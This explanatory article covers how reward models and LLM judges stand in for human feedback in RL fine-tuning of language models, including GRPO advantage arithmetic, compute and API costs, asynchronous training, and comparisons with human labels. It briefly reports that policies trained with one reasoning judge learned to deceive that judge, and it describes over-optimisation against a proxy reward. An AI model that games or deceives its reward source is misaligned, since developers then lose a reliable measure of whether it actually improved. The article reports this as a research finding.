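# Choosing the Reward Model or Judge That Simulates Feedback in RL Fine-Tuning

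## How a model can stand in for human feedback

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training. The model generates responses to prompts, a source of feedback scores them, and a training program adjusts the model's weights so that responses resembling the high-scoring ones become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people provide the feedback by reading pairs of responses and picking the better one. Their time is expensive, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, call the volume of human labelling a major bottleneck. Developers and researchers therefore often replace people with another model or a short program.

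The *policy* is the language model being trained. The *oracle* is whatever gives feedback in place of a person, and it may be inaccurate despite its name. The scores or preferences it produces are *simulated feedback*.

*Online* training produces so much text that it is hard to avoid using a model in place of human raters. The responses come from the current policy rather than a fixed collection, and every update changes the policy, so every step produces text that nobody has rated. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 144,000 questions, sampling 64 answers to each; one pass through that set would produce over nine million answers. In a comparison on a smaller model, they found that training on answers from the current policy did no better at first than training on answers from the starting model, but later did clearly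 better.

### One training step

A step of online RL fine-tuning has four parts. The program draws a batch of prompts, the policy samples several responses to each, the oracle scores the responses, and the program updates the policy. The differences between algorithms lie mostly in how they turn scores into an update. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the score that a response should expect, and rewards the policy for beating the prediction. Shao and colleagues removed that network. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), uses the average score of the responses to the same prompt as the point of comparison. For response *i* in a group with scores *r*, the *advantage* is

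$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and the update pushes the probability of every token in the response up or down in proportion to it.

For example, a prompt might ask a model to explain to a child why the sky is blue. In this example, four responses have invented scores with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Response | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
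| A | 0.3 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| B | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| C | 1.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| D | 1.7 | +0.7 | +1.4 |

The update makes D much more likely, C slightly more likely, B slightly less likely and A much less likely. Adding 10 to all four scores would raise the mean by 10 but leave the differences, and therefore the advantages, unchanged. A lenient oracle and a harsh one therefore train the same policy if the gaps between their scores are the same. If all four responses score 1.0, every difference is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, however good or bad the responses are.

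Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how large the gaps between scores are. If the gaps shrink tenfold, to scores of 0.93, 0.99, 1.01 and 1.07, the advantages are still −1.4, −0.2, +0.2 and +1.4. The policy is therefore updated just as strongly when the oracle's scores barely differ as when they differ widely, even if the small differences are noise. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that dividing by a small standard deviation can make the gradients unstable.

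*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the group behind *Sample-Efficient Alignment*, objects to dividing by the standard deviation for a different reason: it gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never answers correctly. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the mean without this division, and also drops a separate normalisation by response length. With the shrunken scores above, its advantages would be a tenth of their former size. The drawback, according to *GRPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for a widely used open-source implementation, is that the size of each update then depends directly on the raw scale of the reward, which here comes from the oracle. The documentation also offers a compromise, which subtracts the mean within the group and divides by the standard deviation across the whole batch.

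When the oracle can only return right or wrong, the arithmetic has an exact form. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that if *k* of *G* responses are correct, the GRPO update for that prompt equals a direction, pointing from the incorrect responses towards the correct ones, multiplied by

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

This number is the group's standard deviation, σ. It peaks at 0.5 when the group splits evenly and falls to zero when the group is unanimous. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the multiplier is σ squared. The "extra weight" in the complaint about difficulty therefore means that the division narrows the gap between lopsided and evenly split groups, though a lopsided group never gets a larger multiplier than an even one. With eight responses, a group containing one correct answer gets about 66 per cent of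 an even split's multiplier under GRPO and about 44 per cent under Dr. GRPO.

Unanimous groups are common. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability *p*, the chance that all *G* responses are correct or all are wrong is *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. For a question the policy solves one time in twenty, a group of eight has about a 66 per cent chance of being unanimous. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to recorded solve rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset and found that 44 per cent of groups of eight would be unanimous. The share depends on how hard the problems are for the model being trained. Hugging Face's trainer logs this share during a run, as the fraction of samples whose group all received the same score.

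A model that outputs a finely graded score will almost never produce an exact tie, so replacing a right-or-wrong check with such a model mostly eliminates silent groups, in which every response gets the same score and there is no training signal. It is unclear whether the model's small score differences reflect real differences in quality.

### Reward models

A *reward model* is a model trained to output one number for how good a response is. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score. The training data are comparisons: a prompt *x*, a preferred response *y⁺* and a rejected response *y⁻*. To get from comparisons to scores, the standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden quality *r*, and that the probability of someone preferring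 *y* to *y′* depends on the difference:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \text{sigmoid}\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For responses D and A in the example, with scores of 1.7 and 0.3, the difference is 1.4 and the formula predicts that people would prefer D about 80 per cent of the time. For C against B the difference is 0.2 and the prediction is 55 per cent, close to a coin toss. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices probable, by minimising

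$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big(\log\, \text{sigmoid}(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-}))\big)$$

averaged over the comparisons. If the person did choose D over A, the loss on that pair is 0.22. If the person chose A, it is 1.62, and the training step pulls the two scores towards each other and, with enough such pairs, past each other.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a reward model could add any amount to all its scores for one prompt and fit the data equally well. A score of 1.7 on one prompt therefore can't be safely compared with 1.7 on another. GRPO removes this arbitrary amount by subtracting the mean score of the group of outputs for the same prompt. Shao and colleagues cite its fit with reward models as an advantage, since developers typically train these models on comparisons between outputs for the same question.

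### Judges

A *judge* is a language model that receives instructions, the prompt, and one or more responses, and generates its verdict as text. It may need no training of its own, so a developer can start using it once the instructions are written. The developer can include a *rubric* (a list of criteria to check) in the instructions and can have the judge write out its reasoning before the verdict.

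*Pointwise* scoring presents one response at a time and asks for a grade. The grades can be used directly in the group calculation, but a scale of 1 to 10 is coarse, and four competent responses may all receive a 7, which leaves nothing to learn from. *Pairwise* scoring presents two responses and asks which is better. This forces a distinction and matches how people label data, but GRPO needs a number for each response. One way to get these numbers is to compare every response with every other and count the wins, which takes six comparisons for a group of four and 28 for a group of eight. Another is to compare each response with a single reference answer. Some training methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), don't need this conversion. DPO trains on pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

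A judge can also give different answers to the same question, while a reward model is deterministic. Liu and colleagues (2024) count that determinism as a weakness when the aim is to imitate people, whose choices vary. When they replaced their reward model with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model prompted as a pairwise judge, the learning curves became noisier.

### The KL penalty and best-of-n selection

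A reward model learns from a limited collection of responses, usually sampled from the model that the policy starts as. As training moves the policy away from that starting point, its responses look less and less like anything in the collection, and the scores become less trustworthy. The usual safeguard is a penalty on the distance travelled. The training program maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

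where π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and the *KL divergence* D_KL measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that copy. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes a response than the copy does. Suppose the policy now generates a response with about 150 times its original probability. The logarithm is about 5, and with β at 0.04, the setting in *DeepSeekMath*, the penalty comes to 0.2. In the example that is the whole gap between B and C. PPO conventionally subtracts the penalty from the reward token by token; GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term, which keeps it out of the group's mean and standard deviation.

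The penalty makes sense for an oracle that is accurate in one region and unreliable elsewhere. Rule-based checks have no training data to stray from, and Liu and colleagues argue in the R1-Zero paper that the penalty is then unnecessary and that dropping it saves the memory and computation used by the frozen copy. (A rule can still be wrong, as when a checker rejects a correct answer in an unexpected format.) This reasoning has since shaped the defaults of common software. Hugging Face's trainer sets β to zero by default, and the company cites studies of training for reasoning in support. A user who switches to a learned reward model or a judge and keeps this default loses a safeguard because of evidence from a different kind of oracle.

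*Best-of-n selection* uses an oracle's scores without updating the policy. The policy samples *n* responses, the oracle scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score; from the four responses above, it would return D. The level of the scores and the size of the gaps between them don't affect the result, as long as the same response scores highest. The method can only return responses that the policy can already produce. Liu and colleagues observed that limit in one comparison, where a system that paired best-of-n with a fixed policy stopped improving once its reward model had finished learning, while versions that also trained the policy did better.

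### Four kinds of oracle in one framework

The software behind the 2024 experiments is Oat, an open-source framework for online training. It divides the work among *actors*, which generate responses, a *learner*, which updates the weights and sends them back to the actors, and an oracle. Liu, Chen, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *OAT*, list four options for the oracle:

- rule-based functions, which verify an answer by program;
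- a lightweight reward model that runs inside the actor's own process, enough for quick tests on as few as two GPUs;
- a larger reward model on a remote server, with memory and computing power of its own;
- a general language model, queried through OpenAI's API, that ranks responses in pairs.

Rules are the natural choice when a program can check whether an output is correct. Bay and Yearick mention comparing final answers in mathematics, running tests on code and parsing structured output. No such program exists for checking whether a summary is faithful and readable, so a developer has to use a model.

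The list combines a choice of what computes the feedback with a choice of where the computation happens. A reward model does the same job in the actor's process (an *in-process oracle*) as on a separate machine (a *remote oracle*). Moving it to a separate machine makes room for a larger model but adds the work of serving it. Similarly, a team can host a judge on its own hardware instead of using a paid API. The pairings in Oat are convenient combinations, and comparing a small in-process reward model with a large judge behind an API changes size, type and location at once. If the resulting policies differ, a team cannot tell from the comparison alone which of the three was responsible.

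### Two uses of simulated feedback

Researchers use an oracle in place of human labellers so that they can compare training methods cheaply. In 2024, Liu and colleagues used one to study how to choose which pairs of responses to send for labelling, so that a policy learns people's preferences from as few labels as possible. They trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model called Skywork-Reward to provide the labels. With three training objectives, at least three methods and three repetitions of everything, the study required at least 81 runs. These would need about four million labels if each run used its full budget of 50,000 queries. Almost no laboratory could have run the study with human labellers.

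The same reward model also graded the results by deciding how often a trained policy's summary beat a reference summary. This is legitimate because the study's target was, by definition, the reward model's preferences. A method that matches them with fewer queries has succeeded, even if no person shares some of those preferences. The grading would be circular if the study were testing whether the summaries were good.

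Such a study leaves uncertain whether the ranking of methods would hold with a different target. Liu and colleagues have some evidence on this from their runs with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their own method came first under both oracles, but two rival methods showed what they describe as opposite results. One of them, APL, had needed noticeably fewer labels than ordinary online training when the reward model supplied the feedback to the smallest policy. Under the judge, it learned quickly at first and then fell behind. Changing the oracle can therefore change conclusions about the other methods even when the best method stays the same.

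In production, the oracle supplies the reward for a model that people will use. Its scores are now estimates of something else, such as correctness or what users want, and they can be wrong. The policy learns errors that would have been harmless in the research setting, because the update reinforces the responses that the oracle scores higher, whether or not they are better. The oracle's score rises in either case, so the developer needs a separate check to detect the problem.

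In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao and colleagues trained a language model with rewards from a learned reward model, but checked the result separately on mathematics benchmarks with known answers. The model they released reached 88.2 per cent on GSM8K (school-level word problems) and 51.7 per cent on MATH (competition problems). They also noted that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the policy as training proceeds, and they tried retraining it on the policy's newer outputs, mixed with 10 per cent of the earlier data. Summaries, advice and conversation have no answer key, so the separate check usually has to come from people or another model.

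Some experiments combine the two uses to study the errors of the second under the controlled conditions of the first. The researcher treats one oracle, the *gold oracle*, as the truth and trains another, the *proxy*, to imitate it. The policy learns from the proxy and the gold oracle grades the policy, so the researcher can detect *over-optimisation*, where the proxy's score keeps rising while the gold score falls. The 2024 study used part of this arrangement. Its learning system kept its own small reward model, built on a 0.4-billion-parameter network, to predict the Skywork oracle's preferences. Liu and colleagues deliberately made this model much smaller than the oracle because human preferences may be more complex than anything the learner can represent.

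## What it costs to run the reward model or judge

The Skywork oracle is twenty times the size of the small reward model trained to predict its preferences, so it needs about twenty times as much arithmetic to score a response and twenty times as much memory for its weights. This difference can be trivial or can determine the budget of a training run, depending on how much compute the rest of each step uses, where the oracle runs, and whether it only reads the responses or also generates text about them.

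### The arithmetic of one step

A training step with 128 prompts and eight responses to each produces 1,024 responses. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) used these numbers to train a Norwegian model in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, and they also appear in the example configuration in the *RL Training Guide* for OpenRLHF, an open-source training framework. If each prompt and response together total 700 tokens, the reward model or judge has to read about 717,000 tokens a step.

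A model performs about two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter for every token it reads, one multiplication and one addition. At 16 bits, each parameter takes up two bytes of GPU memory. The last column of the table compares the oracle's compute with that of an 8-billion-parameter policy, which uses about two FLOPs per parameter per token to generate the responses and about six to train on them.

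| Oracle | Memory for weights | FLOPs per step | Compared with the policy's own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4B reward model | 0.8 GB | 5.7 × 10¹⁴ | 1% |
| 8B reward model | 16 GB | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 25% |
| 8B reasoning judge, 982 tokens a verdict | 16 GB | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ | 60% |
| 70B reward model | 140 GB | 1.0 × 10¹⁷ | 220% |

An A100, the Nvidia GPU used in several of the experiments below, can perform about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16 bits, though software rarely gets near that peak. At 40 per cent of it, one A100 would score the batch in about 5 seconds with the 0.4-billion model and 90 seconds with the 8-billion one. The 70-billion model would need 13 minutes of A100 time and more than one card, since each A100 has 40 or 80 GB of memory. Two 80 GB cards would hold its weights with only 20 GB to spare.

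The smallest reward models and judges take almost no compute to run, so a team that uses one can ignore most of what follows. At 8 billion parameters the scoring time becomes noticeable, and at 70 billion, running the reward model or judge takes more compute than training the policy.

### Judges that write before they score

The operation count understates how long a reasoning judge takes. A reward model processes all of a response's tokens in parallel in one pass, but a judge writes its verdict one token at a time, and each token requires another pass through all the weights. An 80 GB A100 can read about 2 terabytes a second from its memory, so a pass over 16 GB of weights takes at least 8 milliseconds, and a verdict of 982 tokens takes at least 8 seconds. Reading the response takes about a tenth of a second. Serving software recovers much of the lost throughput by generating many verdicts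 at once, because each pass over the weights then produces a token for every verdict. Memory limits the number of simultaneous verdicts, since the GPU must also store intermediate results for each unfinished verdict, and these grow as the verdict gets longer.

The figure of 982 tokens is the average reasoning length that Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured for an 8-billion-parameter judge in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They also trained versions of the judge that averaged 200 and 43 tokens. In the worked example, 43 tokens of reasoning add 6 per cent to the computation needed to read the responses, 200 tokens add 29 per cent and 982 tokens add 140 per cent. The judge with the longest reasoning produced the policies that the gold oracle rated highest, though those policies had learned to deceive the oracle.

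By default, each training run in the 2026 study used four machines with eight A100s each for the policy and four more for the reasoning judge. A run of up to 1,200 steps took around 120 hours, or six minutes a step. That comes to about 7,700 GPU-hours, half of them for the judge. Liu and colleagues report about two A100-years, or 17,500 GPU-hours, for all the experiments in the 2024 study, so one run with a reasoning judge took more than 40 per cent as much GPU time as that whole study. The judge accounts for only part of the gap, because the 2024 policies wrote short summaries and the 2026 policies could write up to 2,048 tokens. The even split of machines also shows only how much hardware the researchers reserved for the judge, not how heavily the judge used it.

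Liu, Yu and colleagues trained non-reasoning judges with up to 14 billion parameters but stopped at 8 billion for reasoning judges, because larger ones would have cost too much to train and run.

Training a judge takes GPU time before the policy's run begins. One pass through the judge training data took around ten hours on eight A100s. Judges without reasoning worked best after one or two passes, or 80 to 160 GPU-hours. Reasoning judges needed two or three passes, followed by 100 to 200 steps of reinforcement learning on 32 GPUs at around 20 hours per hundred steps, for a total of roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours. That total excludes the time gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model used as the gold oracle, took to label the examples. A developer who only prompts an existing model skips both the training and the labeling.

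Liu, Yu and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning stage helped mainly with formatting. It reduced the share of malformed outputs, such as those in which the judge repeated itself without stopping, from between 5 and 10 per cent to below 1 per cent. Even small failure rates matter in group-based training, because each bad verdict distorts the advantages of the whole group. If verdicts fail independently, the share of groups of eight with at least one failure is about 8 per cent at a failure rate of 1 per cent, 34 per cent at 5 per cent, and 57 per cent at 10 per cent.

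The damage depends on which score the program substitutes. An example in *Reward Loop* (Ding), part of the veRL framework's documentation, substitutes zero. Suppose a judge would give four good responses 7, 7, 8 and 8, but the last verdict is unreadable and becomes a zero. The fourth response then gets an advantage of −1.7, and the policy learns to avoid it. Samuel and colleagues substituted 3 out of 10 because they thought a malformed response from the policy had probably caused the failure. This penalty is milder, and it is justified if they were right about the cause.

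Samuel and colleagues say that most of the hardware resources in their Norwegian project went to the reward models, which were language models prompted as judges. They wanted to train a policy to write fluent Norwegian even if the judge could not. The policy had 11 billion parameters, and the judges they tried included Mistral Large, with 123 billion. A judge of that size performs about 246 billion operations per token, while the policy needs about 88 billion to generate a token and learn from it. The judge also processed more tokens than the policy, because it was instructed to summarise the request, analyse a reference answer and the policy's answer, and assess the policy's answer on five criteria before giving a score from 1 to 10.

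### The quadratic cost of comparing pairs

Pairwise judging multiplies these costs. A group of *G* responses needs *G* pointwise scores, but comparing every response with every other takes

$$\frac{G(G-1)}{2}$$

comparisons. The ratio between the two is (*G* − 1)/2, so it grows with the size of the group. At eight responses it is 28 comparisons against 8 scores, or 3.5 times as many calls to the judge. At 64 responses, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*, it would be 2,016 against 64, or 31.5 times as many.

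Liu, Yu and colleagues trained one set of policies this way, with groups of eight and each response's share of wins as its reward. They report that training took roughly six times as long as with a pointwise judge on the same hardware. Comparing every pair takes 28 calls instead of 8, which accounts for a factor of 3.5. Longer inputs probably explain some of the rest, because each comparison contains the prompt and two responses. If the prompt is 200 tokens and each response is 500, the judge reads 700 tokens and writes 982 in a pointwise call, and reads 1,200 and writes 982 in a pairwise call. Total tokens rise by a factor of about 4.5. Longer verdicts in the pairwise calls would raise it further, as would judging each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the response that comes first, which doubles the calls to 56. The policy's own generation and updates take the same time under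 either method, so the time spent on judging may have grown by a factor of more than six.

The expense prevented larger experiments with pairwise judges, so there is less evidence on the method. Comparing each response with one fixed reference answer would need only eight judge calls per group. DPO with two responses per prompt needs one comparison.

### Where training systems place the oracle

Liu and colleagues observed that generating and labelling responses are the bottleneck in online training. In Oat, they separated these jobs from the weight update so that they could optimise each with its own software. The actors generate responses with vLLM, which is built for fast generation, and the learner updates the weights with DeepSpeed, which spreads the memory needed for training over several GPUs.

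The oracle can run as a separate service, built with a tool called Mosec. With *dynamic batching*, the service waits briefly for requests to accumulate and scores them together. Each request waits slightly longer, but the GPU reads the oracle's weights once for many responses. *Data parallelism* divides the requests among several complete copies of the oracle. *Pipeline parallelism* splits the processing of each request into stages, so one batch can enter the first stage while the previous batch is in the second. *OAT* lists all three techniques for remote oracles, and the same service can evaluate the policy during a run.

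In the 2024 experiments, each run had eight A100s for its learner and actors, and a separate server with sixteen A100s ran the Skywork oracle. The oracle's weights would have fit on one A100, but the server was larger because it handled queries from all the experiments running at the same time. A team that trains one policy at a time benefits less from a shared server.

Liu and colleagues also tested different layouts on one machine with eight 40 GB A100s. The first put actors, oracle and learner on every GPU, which used the hardware fully but had room only for models of 1 billion parameters. The second put actors and oracle on four GPUs and the learner on the other four. It processed 128 samples up to 2.5 times as fast as TRL, Hugging Face's training library. Much of that speedup came from faster generation, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of the layout alone.

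The timings for separate stages are more informative. With models of 6.9 billion parameters, TRL had to split each model's weights across the GPUs to fit in memory, which slowed scoring. Oat's second layout ran whole copies of the oracle in parallel and scored much faster. But its learner was slower than TRL's because it had half the GPUs, and Oat spent considerable time sending weights to the actors, which TRL did not need to do. The comparison describes both libraries as they stood in 2024.

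Current frameworks offer a similar choice. According to Ding, whose page dates from February 2026, veRL by default puts the reward model on the same GPUs as the policy, and the reward model becomes active only after the policy has generated all the responses. The reward model can instead run on a separate pool of GPUs and score each response as soon as it is complete. In both modes the reward models run as independent servers, so they don't share the policy's process even when they share its GPUs. A router spreads the requests among these servers.

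OpenRLHF recommends sharing GPUs when memory allows. Its *Hybrid Engine* documentation describes a setup in which the generation software and the trainer take turns, each releasing most of its memory while the other runs. The reward model can also move to CPU memory while the policy trains. On a machine with eight 80 GB A100s, the documentation suggests giving the generation software 60 per cent of GPU memory for an 8-billion-parameter model and 40 per cent for a 34-billion-parameter one. From about 70 billion parameters, it advises using separate groups of GPUs for each role. A large reward model or judge can also make separate GPUs necessary when the policy is small, since 140 GB of weights would fill more than a fifth of that machine's 640 GB.

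NVIDIA's NeMo RL framework treats the reward model as part of the training environment and gives it its own GPU allocation. The example in NVIDIA's *Environments for GRPO Training* assigns a whole GPU to a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model whose weights take up 1.2 GB. This is simple to configure but leaves most of the GPU's memory unused.

| | In-process oracle | Remote oracle on the team's hardware | Judge behind a paid API |
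|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Shared with the policy | Its own | None for the team to supply |
| Computation | Takes GPU time from generation | Runs on extra GPUs, which may stand idle | Runs on the provider's hardware |
| Waiting | No network delay, but scoring often waits for generation to end | Short network delay; scoring can overlap with generation | Network delay, queues and rate limits |
| Money | Little beyond the existing GPUs | Extra GPUs for the whole run | A charge for every token |
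| Reproducibility | The team keeps the weights | The team keeps the weights; server software can alter results slightly | The provider can change or withdraw the model |

### Scoring while the policy is still generating

Suppose a step takes 120 seconds to generate responses, 90 to score them and 90 to update the policy, or 300 seconds in sequence. If all three stages run at once on different batches, the step takes only as long as the slowest stage, 120 seconds, but this needs three times as many GPUs. If the team instead splits its existing GPUs equally among the stages, each stage takes about three times as long, and the step takes 360 seconds. Splitting them in proportion to the work brings the step back to 300 seconds. Overlap therefore saves GPU time only when it uses GPUs that would otherwise be idle.

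Generation leaves such a gap at its end, when most responses are complete and a few long ones are still growing. In veRL's standalone mode, the completed responses can be scored during this time. VeRL-Omni's *Async Reward for Diffusion Training*, which covers a related framework for image-generating models, makes the same case for multimodal reward models. It adds that the overlap shortens the step when scoring takes a significant amount of time and enough generation remains to run alongside it. The last response can't be scored until it is finished, so a reasoning judge still adds the time for at least one full verdict, about 8 seconds in the earlier example, at the end of every step.

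Scoring of this kind doesn't change what the policy learns, because every response still comes from the current policy. Running the stages on different batches at the same time does change it. The learner updates the weights with an earlier batch while the oracle scores a later one, so the scored batch is *stale* when it reaches the learner, meaning that it came from an older version of the policy.

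Samuel and colleagues ran the policy, the judge and the learner at the same time on different machines, and accepted that every sample would be three steps old when the learner used it. All the machines moved from one step to the next together, so those generating text sometimes had to wait for the longest response to finish. This wasted little compute, since most of the hardware was running the judges. Because the delay was only three steps, they could also keep a simple update rule that doesn't correct for old samples.

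Fully asynchronous systems remove the waiting, so responses can reach the learner at different ages. Samuel and colleagues argue that such systems typically learn too much from problems with short responses, because these finish first. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides a response's age into the policy updates made while it is being generated and those made while it then waits in a pool. Suppose the policy starts a response at version 100 and finishes it at version 102, and the learner uses it at version 105. Its age is five updates, two from generation and three from waiting. If scoring happens after generation, a slow judge lengthens the wait.

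The paper warns that higher throughput does not necessarily improve the policy faster. It varied the maximum age of the samples that an 8-billion-parameter model could learn from during 400 steps. Its proposed method for controlling staleness improved learning over unfiltered asynchronous training on six mathematics benchmarks while keeping the time advantage. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses how stale data affects the convergence of GRPO-style methods and proposes a weighting rule to limit the resulting bias. Its tests include fixed delays and a simulated system in which long responses arrive later than short ones, and its method did best among those compared. Both papers tested reasoning tasks, where a program can often check the answer, so they don't show how much staleness matters with a learned reward model or a judge.

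A common correction weights each token by how much its probability has changed:

$$w = \frac{\text{probability under the trainer's copy of the policy}}{\text{probability when the token was generated}}$$

If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.30 when generating it and the trainer's copy now gives it 0.06, the token's weight is 0.06/0.30 = 0.2. One option in OpenRLHF limits weights to between 0.5 and 5 by default, so this token would get a weight of 0.5. With this option, the policy learns a little too much from outdated tokens. Another option gives tokens outside the range a weight of zero, which discards part of a sample after the team has already paid for the judge to score it.

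OpenRLHF applies these corrections even without deliberate staleness, because its generation and training software do the arithmetic slightly differently and so assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. OpenRLHF describes the shared arrangement as typically the fastest when memory allows, and says that asynchronous training increases throughput but adds noise from old samples. Its main documentation page says asynchronous training gives the highest throughput, with the condition that users have validated convergence.

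### Paying for an API

A judge behind an API needs no GPUs, but the provider charges for the tokens it reads and writes. The cost of a step is

$$\text{cost} = \frac{N_{\text{read}}\,p_{\text{read}} + N_{\text{written}}\,p_{\text{written}}}{10^{6}}$$

where *N* counts tokens and *p* is the price per million. Providers' prices differ widely and change often, so this example uses round numbers of $1 per million tokens read and $4 per million written, which are not any provider's list price. It covers the same 1,024 responses as before and a run of 1,200 steps.

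| Type of verdict | Cost per step | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| A bare score of about ten tokens | $0.76 | $900 |
| A score after 982 tokens of reasoning | $4.74 | $5,700 |
| Reasoning about all 28 pairs in each group | $18.40 | $22,000 |

The judge's instructions add to the cost of every request. A detailed rubric with worked examples, like the one Samuel and colleagues wrote, can be much longer than the response being scored. Instructions of 2,000 tokens would add about $2 to each step with pointwise scoring and $7 with pairwise comparison, though some providers charge less for text that repeats between requests. The team also pays the same rate for failed experiments, repeated runs and evaluations. If it runs the judge on its own hardware, the cost depends on how long the machines run. Liu, Yu and colleagues' judge machines used 3.2 GPU-hours a step, including any idle time.

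APIs also limit how fast a team can send requests. A step with 1,024 pointwise scores sends 1,024 requests at nearly the same time, and a step with pairwise comparison sends 3,584. At a limit of 1,000 requests a minute, the pairwise step would take more than three and a half minutes, however fast the judge was. To handle such limits, veRL includes a component that caps the number of simultaneous requests. Ding recommends sending requests asynchronously so that the program does not wait for each answer before sending the next request.

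A team that runs its own judge can also get more out of each verdict. Liu, Yu and colleagues asked their judges for a whole number from 0 to 9, but did not use that number as the reward. They looked at the probability that the judge assigned to each possible score and took the average:

$$s = \sum_{x=0}^{9} x\,p(x)$$

The reward can be the average of the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, so a judge that puts 60 per cent on a 7 and 40 per cent on an 8 gives a reward of 7.4. This makes ties much rarer at no extra cost, but it requires access to the judge's probabilities, which an API may not provide. gpt-oss-120b was chosen as the gold oracle partly because its weights are open and its reasoning is visible, and the smaller judges were then trained on that reasoning.

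An API judge is harder to hold constant because the provider may update the model behind a general name. Researchers therefore request a dated version where one exists. In 2024 Liu and colleagues used the version of GPT-4o-mini dated 18 July 2024. For a benchmark that allows either GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 as its judge, Liu, Yu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its clearer versioning makes results more stable and reproducible. Once the provider retires a dated version, however, nobody can repeat the run exactly.

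Losing access to a judge halfway through a project is worse than losing it afterwards. If a team trains the first half of its policies with one version and the second half with another, any difference between the halves may come from the judge. GRPO would be affected if the new version ranked responses differently, but not if it only shifted every score by the same amount. Stored verdicts only partly help, because a new run produces responses the old judge never scored. A sensible precaution is to score a fixed set of responses with both versions while both are available, and to repeat at least one earlier run with the new version.

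Keeping the weights removes this problem, but the same response can still receive different scores. One cause is random sampling, which Liu, Yu and colleagues used for their judges' verdicts, as did Samuel and colleagues. Differences in software can also alter a model's probabilities slightly. OpenRLHF has a setting that makes training exactly repeatable but slower.

A provider's terms can rule out an API judge before any of these costs arise. Commercial providers commonly forbid customers to use a model's outputs to develop competing models. A judge's verdicts are outputs, and RL fine-tuning uses them to update the policy's weights, even if the policy is never given the judge's text. Whether a project counts as competing depends on the provider's current wording and on what the team plans to do with the policy. The same question arises when a team uses an API to label data for its own reward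 model, since the finished model reproduces the provider's judgements without further payment. Open-weight models also have licences, but a team can read the licence for the version it downloads and keep both the model and the licence.

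## Comparisons with feedback from people

A reward model or judge can replace people only if policies trained on its feedback are much like policies trained on human feedback. Three research groups tested parts of this condition in 2023 and 2024, and later papers still build on their results. The models they used are now old, so the scores matter less than how the groups set up their comparisons.

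### A simulator of crowdworkers

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built the AlpacaFarm simulator so that researchers could compare training methods on simulated feedback and then run the best ones on feedback from people. To validate it, they ran methods through two pipelines, one with simulated labels and evaluation and one with human labels and evaluation, and compared the rankings.

Every method started from LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, after supervised fine-tuning (training to imitate written answers) on 10,000 instructions. This model wrote two responses to each of another 10,000 instructions, and either crowdworkers or the simulator chose the better one. Dubois and colleagues hired 16 of 34 candidate crowdworkers, choosing those who agreed with the researchers' choices more than 70 per cent of the time.

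The simulator was a pool of 13 judges. Five used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Their prompts differed in format, the number of worked examples and how many pairs they covered at once. Two of the GPT-4 prompts included an instruction to prefer long or short responses. All 13 judges sampled their answers at random, so the same judge could give different answers for the same pair. For training, the program also flipped a quarter of the labels.

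Labels for 1,000 pairs cost $300 from crowdworkers and $6 from the simulator, so the paper's main figure is 50 times cheaper (45 in its introduction). The flips halve the simulator's cost, because replacing half of the labels with free coin tosses flips a quarter of them on average. The evaluation pool, which had no flips, cost $12 per 1,000 pairs, or 25 times less than crowdworkers.

The evaluation pool agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers on 65 per cent of pairs, and another crowdworker agreed with that majority on 66 per cent. The pool therefore did about as well as one more person, though people often disagreed about which response was better.

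The table shows results for the six models that went through both pipelines. A *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the evaluator preferred the model's response to one from Davinci003. Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on its own best-of-n responses, and binary FeedME fine-tunes it on the preferred response from each pair.

| Method | Simulated labels and evaluation | Human labels and evaluation |
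|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Supervised, 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Supervised, 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |

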